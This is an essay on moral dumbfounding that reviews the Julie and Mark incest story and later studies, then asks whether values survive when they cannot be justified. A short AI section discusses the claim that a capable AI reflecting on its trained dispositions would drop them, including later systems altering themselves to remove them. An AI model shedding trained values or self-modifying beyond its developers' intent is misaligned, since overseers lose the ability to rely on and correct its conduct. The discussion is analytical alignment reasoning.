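# Moral dumbfounding and whether values survive when people cannot justify them

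## What moral dumbfounding is and why it matters for AI

In moral psychology, moral dumbfounding is when someone keeps judging an act to be wrong but cannot give a reason. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described it in 2000, and most of the published work on it since has used a single short story about a brother and sister. Psychologists and philosophers care about it because it bears on the old question of whether people reach their moral views by reasoning. It also bears on a newer question about artificial intelligence, which is whether a system that has learned to behave in a certain way would keep doing so after looking for a reason and finding none.

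### The story of Julie and Mark

Julie and Mark are siblings, both in college, who are travelling together in France over the summer. One night, alone in a cabin near a beach, they decide to have sex, mostly out of curiosity. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, they agree not to do it again, and they tell nobody. The secret makes them feel closer. Was it all right for them to do it?

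*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with this story and describes how people tend to respond. Most people immediately say that the sex was wrong, and only then look for a reason. They mention the risk of inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used two forms of birth control. They suggest that the siblings will be harmed emotionally, although in the story they aren't. In *Jonathan Haidt*, a magazine interview (Sommers, 2005), Haidt described the exchange in more detail. He said that nobody responds to the reminder about birth control by saying that they had forgotten it and that the sex was therefore fine. People concede the point and give another reason, and when the person questioning them answers that one, they give another. Eventually they run out of reasons and say something like they can't explain it, they just know it's wrong.

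The contraception, the secrecy and the happy aftermath are harmlessness stipulations, details the researchers wrote into the story to rule out a harm. Western participants usually justify condemning something by citing harm, so a harmless story should leave them with nothing to cite. This only works if participants believe the stipulations, and much of the later dispute is about whether they do.

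### The definition, part by part

The standard definition of moral dumbfounding is "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons", and nearly every word of it has caused some difficulty. It comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a report on a small interview study. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) starts from the same definition, though it rejects most of what Haidt concludes from the phenomenon.

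Haidt defines a moral judgment as an evaluation of a person's actions or character as good or bad, measured against virtues that a culture treats as obligatory. He deliberately leaves the boundary vague, noting that people in some health-conscious circles look down morally on those who eat cheeseburgers. Nothing in the definition limits dumbfounding to incest or other taboos. In the interview, Sommers asked Haidt what makes it true that people in authority should take care of those beneath them. Haidt tried twice to answer, and remarked that he now felt like a subject in one of his own experiments. He finally said that nothing makes it true and that it grows out of who we are, but he did not withdraw the principle. So the judgments subject to dumbfounding include some that most people would be very sorry to lose.

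"Maintenance" means that the person gives the same verdict at the end as at the beginning. "Stubborn" adds that the person has been given an argument that should have changed the verdict, which is hard to establish. Royzman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example. Cassie turns down a can of tuna, a gift from her officemate Bernie, because it has no dolphin-free label. Bernie explains that the can holds Skipjack, a species that dolphins do not swim with. Cassie follows the explanation and still refuses. She may have a good reason that she hasn't mentioned, such as private doubts about Bernie's research or a rule against accepting gifts from colleagues. She is refusing without a reason only if dolphins were her sole worry and she fully believes what Bernie told her. Likewise, in the case of Julie and Mark, an interviewer who has answered every reason a person stated has not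 shown that the person has no others.

The definition also requires people to be "puzzled". Haidt told Sommers that people expect to find reasons and are surprised when they don't, and that some laugh with embarrassment. But others show no discomfort. Scott Murphy, the honours student who conducted the experiment, called them "comfortably dumbfounded" because they say with complete poise that they can't explain it and it's just wrong. On a strict reading of the definition these people don't qualify, which seems odd, since they are if anything the purer case. Later researchers have tended to drop the word. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that definitions vary but generally include two elements, keeping a judgment and lacking reasons that support it. On that reading, people are morally dumbfounded when they maintain a moral judgment but can't give a reason that supports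 it, whether or not this bothers them.

The last part, "without supporting reasons", is the most contested. McHugh and colleagues call a reply like "it's just wrong to have sex with your brother" an unsupported declaration. It could be dumbfounding, because the speaker has only repeated the verdict, or it could be an appeal to a rule against incest, which the siblings broke. Royzman and colleagues take the second view. They accept a reason if it makes sense to the person who offers it and has some standing in an existing moral tradition, and some traditions built on duty or character would condemn the siblings without mentioning harm.

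McHugh and colleagues avoid this disagreement by ignoring unsupported declarations and counting only admissions of having no reason, where the participant selects the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". This stricter measure of dumbfounding is much less ambiguous, but it still records what people can produce on the spot. A person may well have a reason that they can't put into words when a stranger asks for it.

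### Intuition, reasoning, rationalization and reflection

Haidt used moral dumbfounding to argue against a view of moral judgment he calls rationalist. In that view, a person weighs harm, rights and fairness, and condemns an act only if she finds something wrong with it. In Haidt's own social intuitionist model, people reach a verdict first and do most of their reasoning afterwards.

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it. Native English speakers can hear that "a red big car" is wrong, but most could not state the rule for ordering adjectives. A moral intuition works the same way, but comes with a feeling of approval or disapproval. Haidt says that intuition is a form of cognition, so his contrast between intuition and reasoning differs from the familiar one between emotion and thought.

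Reasoning, by contrast, has steps, and the person is aware of at least some of them. An example is adding up fuel and parking to work out whether the train is cheaper than driving.

A rationalization is a reason that a person gives to defend a judgment after making it, but that did not cause the judgment. Haidt compares the person to a press secretary who defends a tax cut as a cure for recession, six months after defending the same cut as a use for the surplus. Pointing out the contradiction does not change the policy, because neither argument influenced the president's decision to adopt it. A rationalization can be a good argument, but one sign that it did not produce the judgment is that the judgment stays the same when the argument is refuted. This is why Haidt found the exchange about Julie and Mark so telling. If worry about inbreeding had produced the verdict, the reminder about contraception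 should have weakened it. However, a judgment that rests on four reasons will survive the loss of three, so its persistence is suspicious only once all four have been refuted.

Reflection is thinking again about a judgment while considering the reasons for and against it. Haidt's model includes two ways this can happen. First, a person can argue herself out of an intuition by logic alone, which he expects to be rare and to occur mainly when the intuition is weak and she has plenty of mental capacity available. When the intuition is strong, he thinks she will often state the reasoned judgment but still hold the intuitive one beneath the surface. Second, she can imagine the situation from someone else's position, which can trigger a new intuition that competes with the first.

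Haidt says explicitly that this account describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should make them. He cites evidence that people who follow their moral intuitions often cause bad outcomes in public policy and health. A dumbfounded person may therefore be right or wrong about the siblings.

### Keeping a judgment and lacking a reason

Discussions of dumbfounding often conflate persistence, which is keeping the same judgment after a challenge, with lacking a reason for that judgment. Either can occur without the other, so there are four possible cases: both, persistence alone, lack of a reason alone, and neither.

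| | Keeps the judgment | Gives up the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a reason** | Ordinary conviction: the challenge failed to remove every reason | Change of mind: a stronger reason on the other side won |
| **Has no reason** | Moral dumbfounding | The judgment goes when its reasons go |

Everyone in the left-hand column persists in their judgment, but only those in the bottom-left cell are dumbfounded. A count of the people who still condemn Julie and Mark at the end of an interview can therefore include people who are not dumbfounded.

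As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people condemn the siblings at first and 70 still condemn them after the interview. Of those 70, 60 have reasons the interviewer never addressed, and the other ten are dumbfounded. If all 30 people who changed their minds did so because they ran out of reasons, then 40 people lacked a reason and ten of them kept the judgment anyway. If only two of the 30 ran out, and the other 28 still had a reason but were persuaded by a better one, then 12 people lacked a reason and ten of them kept the judgment. The rate of dumbfounding is 10% in both cases, but the share of people without a reason who kept their judgment is 25% in the first and about 83% in the second.

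How many people lack reasons for a moral judgment is a separate question from what those people do with the judgment. A low rate of dumbfounding might mean that people drop judgments they can't support, or that hardly anyone lacks support. The usual measure doesn't separate these possibilities very well because it offers too few answers. McHugh and colleagues give participants three choices: an admission that they have no reason, "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason", and "There is nothing wrong". Anyone who has given up the judgment has to choose the last, whatever made them give it up.

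### Trained dispositions and the dissolution claim

The second question is the one that matters for AI. A trained disposition is a stable tendency to act or judge in a certain way that training has produced in an AI system. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, in which the company sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, contains a convenient example: a model could learn always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. Developers could instil this by rewarding replies that contain the recommendation, without ever giving a reason for it. The model would then have the tendency even in the unusual conversations where the advice does the person no good. (Anthropic's own worry about such a rule is that the model might generalize from it, and come to treat itself as the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person's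 needs. This is part of why the company tries to explain the rules it imposes.)

The dissolution claim is that a capable AI system will give up a trained disposition if it reflects on it and finds no reason for it. If that is true, good conduct that rests on training alone would last only until the system examined it closely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to this claim in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that seeds of curiosity or kindness in an AI "are liable to get ripped out" once it reflects. But they also think an AI could keep a very strange goal indefinitely, much as people go on loving their families without feeling any need to argue for it, so they do not hold the claim in its general form.

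People who keep values they cannot justify look like a counterexample to the dissolution claim. They can reflect, and they keep the judgment even after searching for a reason and reporting that there isn't one. If the claim rests on a general principle that any mind able to reflect will drop what it cannot justify, a single clear human case refutes that principle. The human case is only an analogy, and counts for less, if the claim rests on something particular to AI systems. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, already cites humans against a related worry, but it does so because people seldom stop to re-examine their highest priorities. Dumbfounding would be harder to reconcile with the dissolution claim, because the interviewer has made the person stop and examine the judgment.

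The counterexample could fail in several ways. The people in question may have reasons after all, like Cassie with her unspoken doubts. A few minutes of cross-examination by a psychologist may be too little reflection to show anything, and someone who laughs nervously in the interview may have changed her mind a month later. People may also keep a disposition they have come to doubt only because they can't remove it. Someone who decides that her revulsion at incest is baseless can't simply delete it, and if Haidt is right about strong intuitions, it will stay with her whatever she says out loud. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* grants that today's AI systems are in the same position, but expects that later ones will be able to alter themselves freely. If so, those systems could remove dispositions that people are stuck with.

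## How often people keep a judgment and admit they have no reason

In 1993 Haidt and two colleagues compared how people of different nationalities, ages and social classes reason about acts that offend people but hurt nobody. They asked participants in Brazil and the United States about acts such as cutting up the national flag to clean a bathroom, or a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. When asked for reasons, some participants in both countries said only "Because it's wrong to eat your dog" or something similar. In the doctoral thesis *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!” Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, McHugh (2018) takes these replies as the earliest evidence of moral dumbfounding, although the 1993 study was not designed to test for it. The interview study that gave the phenomenon its name came seven years later.

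### The interviews of 2000

Björklund and colleagues gave 30 people five tasks each in that study. The control task was the Heinz dilemma, from Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied moral reasoning. In it, a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. The dilemma sets one person's interests against another's, and the researchers expected people to work through it analytically.

Two more tasks were stories that the researchers wrote to be offensive but harmless. One was the story of Julie and Mark. In the other, a woman who works in a medical school's pathology lab takes home a piece of flesh from a cadaver, cooks it and eats it.

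In the last two tasks, the experimenter asked participants to do something. In one, he asked them to drink from a glass of juice, dipped a sterilized cockroach into it, and asked them to drink again. In the other, he offered them two dollars to sign a piece of paper and then rip it up. Signing meant selling their soul, after death, to Scott Murphy, though a note at the bottom explained that this was not a legal or binding contract. The researchers called these the non-moral tasks, and neither act is immoral in any ordinary sense. The cockroach is clean and the contract commits nobody to anything. Someone who refuses is therefore much like someone who condemns Julie and Mark, with a strong sense of what not to do but little to say in its defence.

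After each verdict or decision, the experimenter played devil's advocate. If a participant condemned the act in one of the harmless stories, the experimenter mainly argued that nobody was harmed and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. The team filmed these exchanges. Participants then rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how far their answer rested on reasoning or gut feeling.

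The researchers recorded a range of signs of dumbfounding rather than relying on a single test. McHugh later reviewed these signs: admissions of having no reason, unsupported declarations, saying "I don't know", dropping an argument halfway, and higher ratings of confusion and gut feeling. The researchers compared how often each sign appeared in the Heinz task and in the other four. People made the fewest unsupported declarations about Heinz, and significantly more about Julie and Mark, the incest case. They were also least likely to say outright that they couldn't explain their judgment about Heinz, and significantly more likely to say so about incest, cannibalism and selling their soul.

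In his lecture notes on moral dumbfounding, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill argues that critics have forgotten that the finding was a comparison. If the claim is that harmless offences dumbfound people more often than ordinary dilemmas do, showing that few people are dumbfounded by incest does not refute it. A critic would have to show that the Heinz dilemma dumbfounds just as many people.

McHugh points out a flaw in this comparison. Most participants thought that Heinz did nothing wrong, and most thought that the siblings and the lab worker did, so the researchers were comparing people who defended an act with people who condemned one, as well as comparing two kinds of story. Someone who approves of the theft can justify it by pointing to the wife's life, and is unlikely to say that the act was wrong but they can't explain why. A fairer test would use a sample in which most people condemn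 Heinz as well. A later study in India had such a sample, although nobody had designed it for this purpose.

Björklund and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, in which half the participants had to do an attention task at the same time. The distraction made dumbfounding more common, but it did not change people's judgments or make them easier to persuade. This suggests that people can keep a judgment even when they can think of fewer reasons for it. But the researchers left this version out of the 2000 manuscript, and two of them summarized it in a sentence eight years later.

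The 2000 study never passed peer review. It exists as a 29-page report in a Lund University series and as a downloadable manuscript. The nearest thing to a follow-up was a 2001 study by Haidt and another colleague, who found that on some issues conservatives stuttered, said "I don't know" and admitted they couldn't explain themselves more than liberals did. Apart from that, psychologists and philosophers relied on results from the 2000 study's 30 participants for most of two decades.

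### Where the figure of 68% comes from

A table in the 2000 manuscript shows that 20% of participants said at the start of the session that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and 32% said so by the end. Royzman and colleagues took the remaining 68%, who still did not approve, as the study's implied estimate of how many people were dumbfounded.

In a sample of 30, that is about 20 people. But the figure includes everyone who had not changed their mind, including any who still had a reason the interviewer had not answered.

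Treating everyone who didn't change their mind as dumbfounded would give absurd results for the Heinz discussion, because it would include people who had defended their original view fluently throughout.

The two percentages are more useful as a measure of persistence. If everyone who did not approve at the start disapproved, then 80% disapproved before the argument and 68% after it, so about 85% of the original disapproval remained. This is a net figure, and in a group this small it depends on three or four people changing their minds. According to McHugh, Björklund and colleagues never published a rate of dumbfounding. They called admissions of having no reason the "clearest evidence" of it, but did not say that a person had to make one to count as dumbfounded.

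### Turning dumbfounding into a question with three answers

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) tried to repeat the interviews and settle on something they could count. An interviewer challenged the reasons participants gave for their judgments of four stories: Heinz, incest, cannibalism, and the trolley dilemma, in which someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley heading towards five others. The rate was 17% for admissions of having no reason and 9% for unsupported declarations.

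Both figures are far below 68%, mainly because they no longer include interviewees who kept condemning the siblings and kept giving reasons.

Interviews are slow, so the team next built a computer version. Participants read a story, judge the act it describes, and read counterarguments to the usual reasons for condemning it. They then see what the team calls the critical slide, which contains a defense of the act and the question of how it could be wrong. They can say that nothing is wrong, say that they have a valid reason, or choose the dumbfounded answer, whose wording turned out to matter a great deal.

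At first, the answer that counted as dumbfounded was an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong", and people chose it at high rates for every story. The team then repeated the task with a group of college students and a group recruited through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. This time, the dumbfounded answer was "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", and 20% of the students and 16% of the MTurk group chose it.

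The declaration was understandably more popular, since it suits a person who thinks the rule against incest is reason enough, a person who has another reason but doesn't bother to give it, and a person who has no reason but would rather not say so. The admission suits only the last of these, and requires them to say they have no reason. Looking back on the 2017 interviews, McHugh and colleagues report that people who ended up dumbfounded had longer silences, expressed more doubt and made more attempts to come up with a reason. They conclude that people find the admission unpleasant and avoid it when they can.

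The stricter measure of dumbfounding is therefore conservative. It screens out people who had a rule in mind, as it should, but it also misses people who had no reason and bluffed. The 2017 team could identify some of the bluffers because participants could type an answer in their own words. When the researchers added those who typed only an unsupported declaration, the rate rose from 20% to 32% among the students and from 16% to 24% online. Whether these people belong in the count depends on the old disagreement about whether "it's just wrong" states a norm or merely repeats the verdict.

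People admitted to having no reason for their judgment at similar rates in the face-to-face interview (17%) and on the computer task (20% and 16%). If people in the interviews had admitted this only to stop a persistent stranger's questions, we would expect a clearly lower rate on the computer, where there was no interviewer, but the rates were about the same.

The computer results also have a weakness. The interviews showed a robust difference between the two "intuition" stories (incest and cannibalism) and the two "reasoning" stories (Heinz and the trolley), but the later computer versions showed much less evidence of one. Butterfill suspects that some online participants were rushing through the questions, which is hard to rule out. Someone who clicks at random on a question with three answers picks the dumbfounded answer a third of the time. If one participant in ten clicked at random,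 that alone would add about three percentage points to the rate for every story and blur the differences between stories.

### Participants in China, India and the Middle East

Until 2023, every published study of dumbfounding had used Western participants. McHugh and colleagues then gave the computer task to three new groups. In China, 42 students at Luoyang Normal University judged all four stories in Chinese translation, and another 123 judged only the cannibalism story. In India, 181 people judged all four in English. The third group came mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, with the most participants from Sudan, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. The researchers thought the incest and cannibalism stories might offend this group too much, so they replaced them with two milder ones. In one, a man breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. In the other, which goes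 back to the 1993 study, a family eats its dog after a car kills it.

Participants rated each act from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right) and then read three counterarguments. After each counterargument, they answered whether they still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason. They then saw the critical slide and rated the act again. Participants counted as dumbfounded only if they admitted they had no reason.

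| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Trolley | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Incest | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Cannibalism | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Broken promise | not used | not used | 9% |
| Eating the dog | not used | not used | 16% |
| At least one of the four | 50% | 49% | 39% |

Among the 123 Chinese students who judged only the cannibalism story, the rate was 38%, the highest in the whole set.

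The figures for the Middle East and North Africa are slightly too low because McHugh and colleagues divided by all 253 participants, though many skipped some of the stories. Among those who answered the question, the rates are 14% for Heinz, 23% for the trolley, 10% for the promise and 19% for the dog. People who skipped stories also had fewer chances to be dumbfounded, which lowers the 39% in the bottom row.

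In the bottom row, about half of the Chinese and Indian participants were dumbfounded at least once, compared with 20% or so for a typical story, but they judged four stories and so had more chances to be dumbfounded. The Indian figure was 49%. It would have been about 59% if each participant had had the same chance of being dumbfounded by a given story, independently of the other stories. The admissions were therefore somewhat concentrated among certain people, with some making several and others none. That could mean that some people are more prone to dumbfounding, or only that some are more willing to admit it.

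McHugh and colleagues also give a combined figure for all their participants, 256 out of 513, or almost half. But the samples they describe add up to 599 people, and 256 out of 599 is 43%. Of those 599 people, 123 saw only one story.

The traits the researchers measured explained very little about who was dumbfounded. In India, people who put more weight on competing and succeeding were slightly less likely to admit they had no reason, perhaps because they saw admitting it as a failure. But the measured traits together accounted for about 7% of the variation, and in the other two groups such traits did not predict how often people were dumbfounded overall.

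McHugh and colleagues found that each rate was significantly greater than zero, but a few careless clicks would be enough to produce that result. The better evidence that dumbfounding occurs outside the West is that rates fell in roughly the same range as in the 2017 computer task with Western participants, which was 11% to 25% depending on the story. However, the participants were more like the usual Western students than their locations suggest. All of them were at a university, had degrees or were recruited through a university, and those outside China took the survey in English. So dumbfounding is not peculiar to the West, but most of what is known about it still comes from educated young people and, apart from the work of Royzman and colleagues, largely from a single group of researchers.

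### What it means to be dumbfounded by Heinz

The story that dumbfounded the most people varied by region. In Western samples it is usually the incest story, but in China it was cannibalism, and in India and the Middle East it was the trolley story. The trolley result counts against the view that dumbfounding is a response to disgusting but harmless acts, because the story contains nothing disgusting and someone dies in it.

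India is where the fairer test of the original comparison turned up. There, 72% of participants rated Heinz's theft as wrong at the outset, compared with 64% for incest, so the two stories no longer differed much in whether people condemned them. Among the Indian participants who chose one of the two "It's wrong" answers, the share who admitted having no reason was:

- 15% for Heinz
- 30% for cannibalism
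- 30% for incest
- 34% for the trolley

Björklund and colleagues were right that people find it easier to give reasons about Heinz, and not only because their own participants approved of him. But people had the most trouble giving reasons about the trolley, which is also a standard exercise in careful moral reasoning. When McHugh and colleagues grouped the stories into reasoning and intuition, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of story in India or in China. Heinz looks like an easy case to give reasons about, and it doesn't seem to represent a whole class of dilemmas.

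One objection in the later dispute is that participants privately doubt the incest story's stipulations that no one is harmed, and so have a reason for their judgment after all. But some people are dumbfounded even by Heinz. The Heinz and trolley stories contain no such stipulations, so this doubt can't explain why anyone is dumbfounded by them.

However, these cases make the admission harder to interpret. Someone who says she can't think of a reason why it is wrong to push a man to his death presumably knows that he dies, and anyone who condemns Heinz can say that he stole. But participants reach the question only after reading three counterarguments and a statement in defence of the act. Many of them probably mean that they can't think of a reason that would stand up to these arguments. McHugh and colleagues consider a version of this worry, that people might choose the admission because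 they lack confidence in their reasons. They reply that the answer is plainly worded, that people dislike giving it, and that a person who keeps a judgment after her reasons have been defeated is still dumbfounded.

That seems right, but it means the rates measure how many people keep a judgment without a reason they are willing to defend, which is a broader group than people with no reason at all. This broader group is still relevant to whether values survive scrutiny, because its members have conceded the argument, at least for now, and kept their judgment.

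Some of the Heinz figures are also doubtful because participants' answers don't match their later ratings. In the Chinese group of 42, 28 people chose one of the two "It's wrong" answers about Heinz, but at most ten of them rated the theft as wrong when they rated it again a moment later, so at least 18 did not. The mismatch probably arose because the question has no answer for someone who is undecided or who thinks the theft was wrong in one way and right in another. All eight of the Chinese participants who count as dumbfounded by Heinz could be people of this kind. The Indian group was much more consistent, with 132 people choosing an "It's wrong" answer about Heinz and 138 rating the theft as wrong afterwards, so the 20 Indian participants who admitted having no reason probably were dumbfounded.

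### Whether the judgments moved

The rates don't show what proportion of the people who ran out of reasons kept their judgment. No study described so far set out to measure that, but McHugh and colleagues asked for ratings before and after the counterarguments, which allows a rough estimate.

The average ratings hardly changed after the arguments. In China, the rating for incest stayed at 2.9 out of 7, and the rating for cannibalism went from 1.5 to 1.6. In India, the ratings for Heinz, the trolley and cannibalism were unchanged to one decimal place, and the rating for incest rose from 2.6 to 2.9, a change small enough to be chance. These averages measure persistence, so alone they are no more informative about dumbfounding than the 68% was. They are more useful when compared with how often people admitted having no reason.

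In India, 115 people rated the act in the incest story as wrong before the counterarguments and 109 did afterwards, a net loss of six. Meanwhile, 33 people said that it was wrong and that they couldn't think of a reason. If the six who left had all run out of reasons, then 39 people ran out, and 33 of them, about 85%, kept the judgment. The other stories show a similar pattern. The number of Indian participants who condemned the trolley pusher fell by two, and the numbers who condemned cannibalism and Heinz rose slightly, while between 20 and 47 people admitted having no reason in each case.

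This estimate is crude because a small net loss could hide many people changing their minds in opposite directions, and some of the 33 may have started out neutral. Large hidden shifts are unlikely, however, because participants also rated how much they had changed their minds, and the Indian averages were around 2 on a scale where 1 means "not at all". The safer conclusion is that, within a session of about 20 minutes, people kept a judgment they could not defend much more often than they dropped it.

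Most people didn't seem troubled, either. Average confusion ratings ranged from 1.9 to 3 out of 7 across all the samples. For every story, including those about incest and cannibalism, participants also rated their judgments as based more on reason than on gut feeling. These averages cover all participants, most of whom said they had reasons, so they can't show how the dumbfounded minority felt. But they don't suggest that many people were visibly distressed, and those whom Murphy called comfortably dumbfounded may not have been unusual.

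Only the broken promise story clearly changed people's judgments. Its average rating rose from 3.9 to 4.4, from just below neutral to just above it, and the number of people who rated the man's conduct as wrong fell from 75 to 47. Only 22 people said that it was wrong and that they had no reason, the lowest rate for any story. So the task can change minds, at least when people care little about the verdict. Those who excused the man may have run out of reasons to blame him, but they may equally have had a good reason to excuse him, that a son has better uses for his time than visiting a grave every week.

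## Whether dumbfounded people have reasons after all

People who say they can't think of a reason for condemning Julie and Mark may still have one. They may doubt that the siblings really came to no harm, or think incest is wrong whether or not it does harm, and something about the interview may keep them from saying so. If nearly everyone who seems dumbfounded has such a reason, their responses can't show much about whether people keep their values without reasons for them.

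### Ordinary reasons to condemn the siblings

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson made this argument in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012). *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) summarizes it before testing a later version. Jacobson thinks that Julie and Mark were "reckless and licentious", however well the night turned out. He calls the contraception a red herring because he thinks the real danger was to their relationship as brother and sister. He also sees a reason to object to the cannibalism in the other story, because people would be less willing to leave their bodies to the lab if word got out about what the lab worker did.

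Royzman and colleagues adopt another of his points, that one can condemn the siblings by nearly every standard in Western moral philosophy without showing that they hurt anyone. Someone who judges acts by duty can say that they broke a rule, and someone who judges by character can say that decent people don't treat a sibling as an experiment. A rule utilitarian, who judges acts by the rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them, can say that families are better off with a firm rule against incest, even if one breach does no damage. An interviewer who keeps repeating that nobody got hurt therefore refutes only people who think an act must cause harm to be wrong.

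Jacobson argues that people with such reasons say they have none because they have given up on the argument and conceded to the person in charge. Royzman and colleagues add that, under the rules of conversation, participants take the interviewer's statement that no harm was done as an instruction to answer as though it were true. A child asked how long a man takes to walk ten miles at four miles an hour soon learns not to object that he would get tired. Participants may be treating the story in the same way, in which case we would learn from their silence about harm what they think the exercise allows, but little about what they believe.

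Royzman and colleagues also accuse Haidt's team of refusing to count some good reasons. The team regarded people as dumbfounded if they still wouldn't drink the juice after hearing that the cockroach was sterile. But drinking it would be unpleasant, which is a reason to refuse, just as it is with a mild electric shock. Similarly, the interviewer told people who condemned the siblings that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. But Haidt's later theory of moral foundations includes purity among the several things people moralize about. One item on its questionnaire reads "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Someone who sincerely agrees with this has a reason to condemn the siblings, and the interviewer had ruled it out in advance.

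That complaint about the scoring is fair, but it doesn't explain why people who held such a principle would abandon it so easily. Royzman and colleagues needed experiments to explain that.

### Whether people believe the story

In the first of their three studies, they gave the story to 24 undergraduates during a break in class. They didn't ask whether the siblings had done wrong. They asked how believable various parts of the story were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and got these averages:

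- 83 for the siblings keeping the secret
- 37 for their never having sex again
- 25 for the sex not damaging their relationship
- 20 for there being no bad consequences for them or those close to them

All 24 rated at least one of these at 40 or below, and 16 rated at least one at 10 or below. The students also predicted what would happen to such a couple in the real world. Their predictions averaged −68 on a scale from −100 (complete confidence in a bad effect) to 100 (complete confidence in a good one).

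However, people can find a story unbelievable and still accept it for the sake of argument. Readers of Kafka don't believe that a man can wake up as an insect, but they can still discuss whether his family treats him badly. The low ratings show that the students thought the story far-fetched, but not that people who condemn the siblings do so because they assume the siblings will suffer.

Royzman and colleagues reply that people are bad at keeping real-world beliefs out of their judgments of a story. They cite a 1980 experiment in which participants read made-up cases suggesting that risk-takers make good firefighters, or bad ones. Participants went on judging as if the link were real even after the experimenters had thoroughly discredited the cases. This shows how hard it is to set a belief aside on request, but it doesn't entirely suit a defence of human rationality, because the participants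 kept a newly acquired belief after losing the evidence that had produced it.

### Withdrawing reasons while still believing them

The second study tested the suspicion about interviews directly. Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 undergraduates one at a time, following the 2000 procedure fairly closely but adding to the story that the siblings had no regrets. Twenty-one of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK.

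These students then chose their reasons from a printed list of five. Two were that the sex will harm the siblings or will harm people close to them, two were that it *could have* harmed either group, and the fifth was inbreeding. A reminder that no harm occurred rebuts the "will" reasons but not the "could have" reasons. People can condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, for example, while accepting that he hurt nobody. Students could also add their own reasons, and ten did, all appealing to a moral norm. Six of the ten began with an unsupported declaration such as "It's immoral". When the interviewer prompted them, all six expanded it into an argument, for instance that incest is inherently immoral and that this was incest.

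The menu had a sixth option for students who found no good reason. It began with "I don't have a strong reason at this point," followed by a statement that the act just felt wrong.

The interviewer then read a fixed speech about consent, contraception and secrecy to 19 of the 21 students, since the other two had already chosen the sixth option. The speech ended by stating as "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons listed per student fell from about two to 0.28. Thirteen students now chose the sixth option, which brought the total to 15 out of 21. Seven of the ten who had appealed to a norm ended up saying they had no strong reason, although nothing in the speech concerned norms.

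By the usual signs, most of these students were dumbfounded. They frowned, said the exercise was confusing, dropped their arguments and kept their verdict. For the belief check, the interviewer then asked whether they could believe that the sex would not damage the relationship, and whether they could believe that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Of the 21 students, 19 answered no to the first question and all answered no to the second.

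The interviewer pointed out to 17 students that they had withdrawn reasons they still believed, and all of them agreed that they shouldn't have. Six couldn't explain why they had done it. Most of the others said that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. Royzman and colleagues compare telling a psychologist that one has no reason with making a false confession to a detective.

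This is the strongest evidence against the interview method, and it should change how one reads the older results. In this study, students' saying that they had no strong reason was almost no evidence that they lacked one. All 13 students who said so after hearing the challenge kept their judgment, which would be impressive persistence if they had lacked reasons. But all 13 still expected harm, so they belong with people who have ordinary convictions.

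There are two reasons for caution. First, the students may have been as compliant in the debriefing as they were in the interview, because the same person was pointing out another inconsistency to them. Second, the question about consequences sets a very strict standard, since few acts can be guaranteed to have no bad consequences for anybody. Five of the seven students who thought the sex was OK also couldn't believe it would have none, so expecting bad consequences can't be enough to make people condemn it. The question about the relationship separated the groups much better, since only one of the seven who approved expected the sex to damage it.

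### From 53 students to one

In the third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to find out how many people are dumbfounded after excluding everyone who has a reason. They gave 53 undergraduates three surveys over a semester. In the first, the students read the story, judged it and explained their judgment. In the second, four weeks later, they said which of two views they identified with: that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong only when someone gets hurt, or that it is wrong even when nobody does. The researchers then repeated the belief check. The last survey, two weeks after that, measured disgust, politics and the desire to seem consistent or respectable.

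The delays made it harder for students to tailor their beliefs to a verdict they had just given. A student counted as lacking a reason only if she thought breaking norms is wrong solely when it does harm, accepted that the relationship would not suffer, and accepted that there would be no bad consequences. Only 14 of the 53 met all three conditions.

Of all 53 students, 36 had said that the sex was not OK. They included four of the 14 (29%) and 32 of the other 39 (82%), a large difference in the direction a rationalist would predict. Belief about the relationship also predicted the verdict better than disgust did, and disgust added nothing significant once the analysis took that belief into account.

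The study also provides evidence on the old disagreement about "it's just wrong". The twenty students who gave an unsupported declaration in the first survey were significantly more likely than the rest to say, four weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. This supports reading the declaration as a short statement of a norm. When the students who held this view gave a further reason for it, 71% of the reasons appealed to bad effects on society or people in general. Many of them apparently had a reason behind the declaration that they could give if asked.

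Royzman and colleagues then interviewed the four students who had answered "not OK" without an apparent reason. After the interviews, they counted one student out of 53 (1.9%) as dumbfounded, which was not significantly greater than zero.

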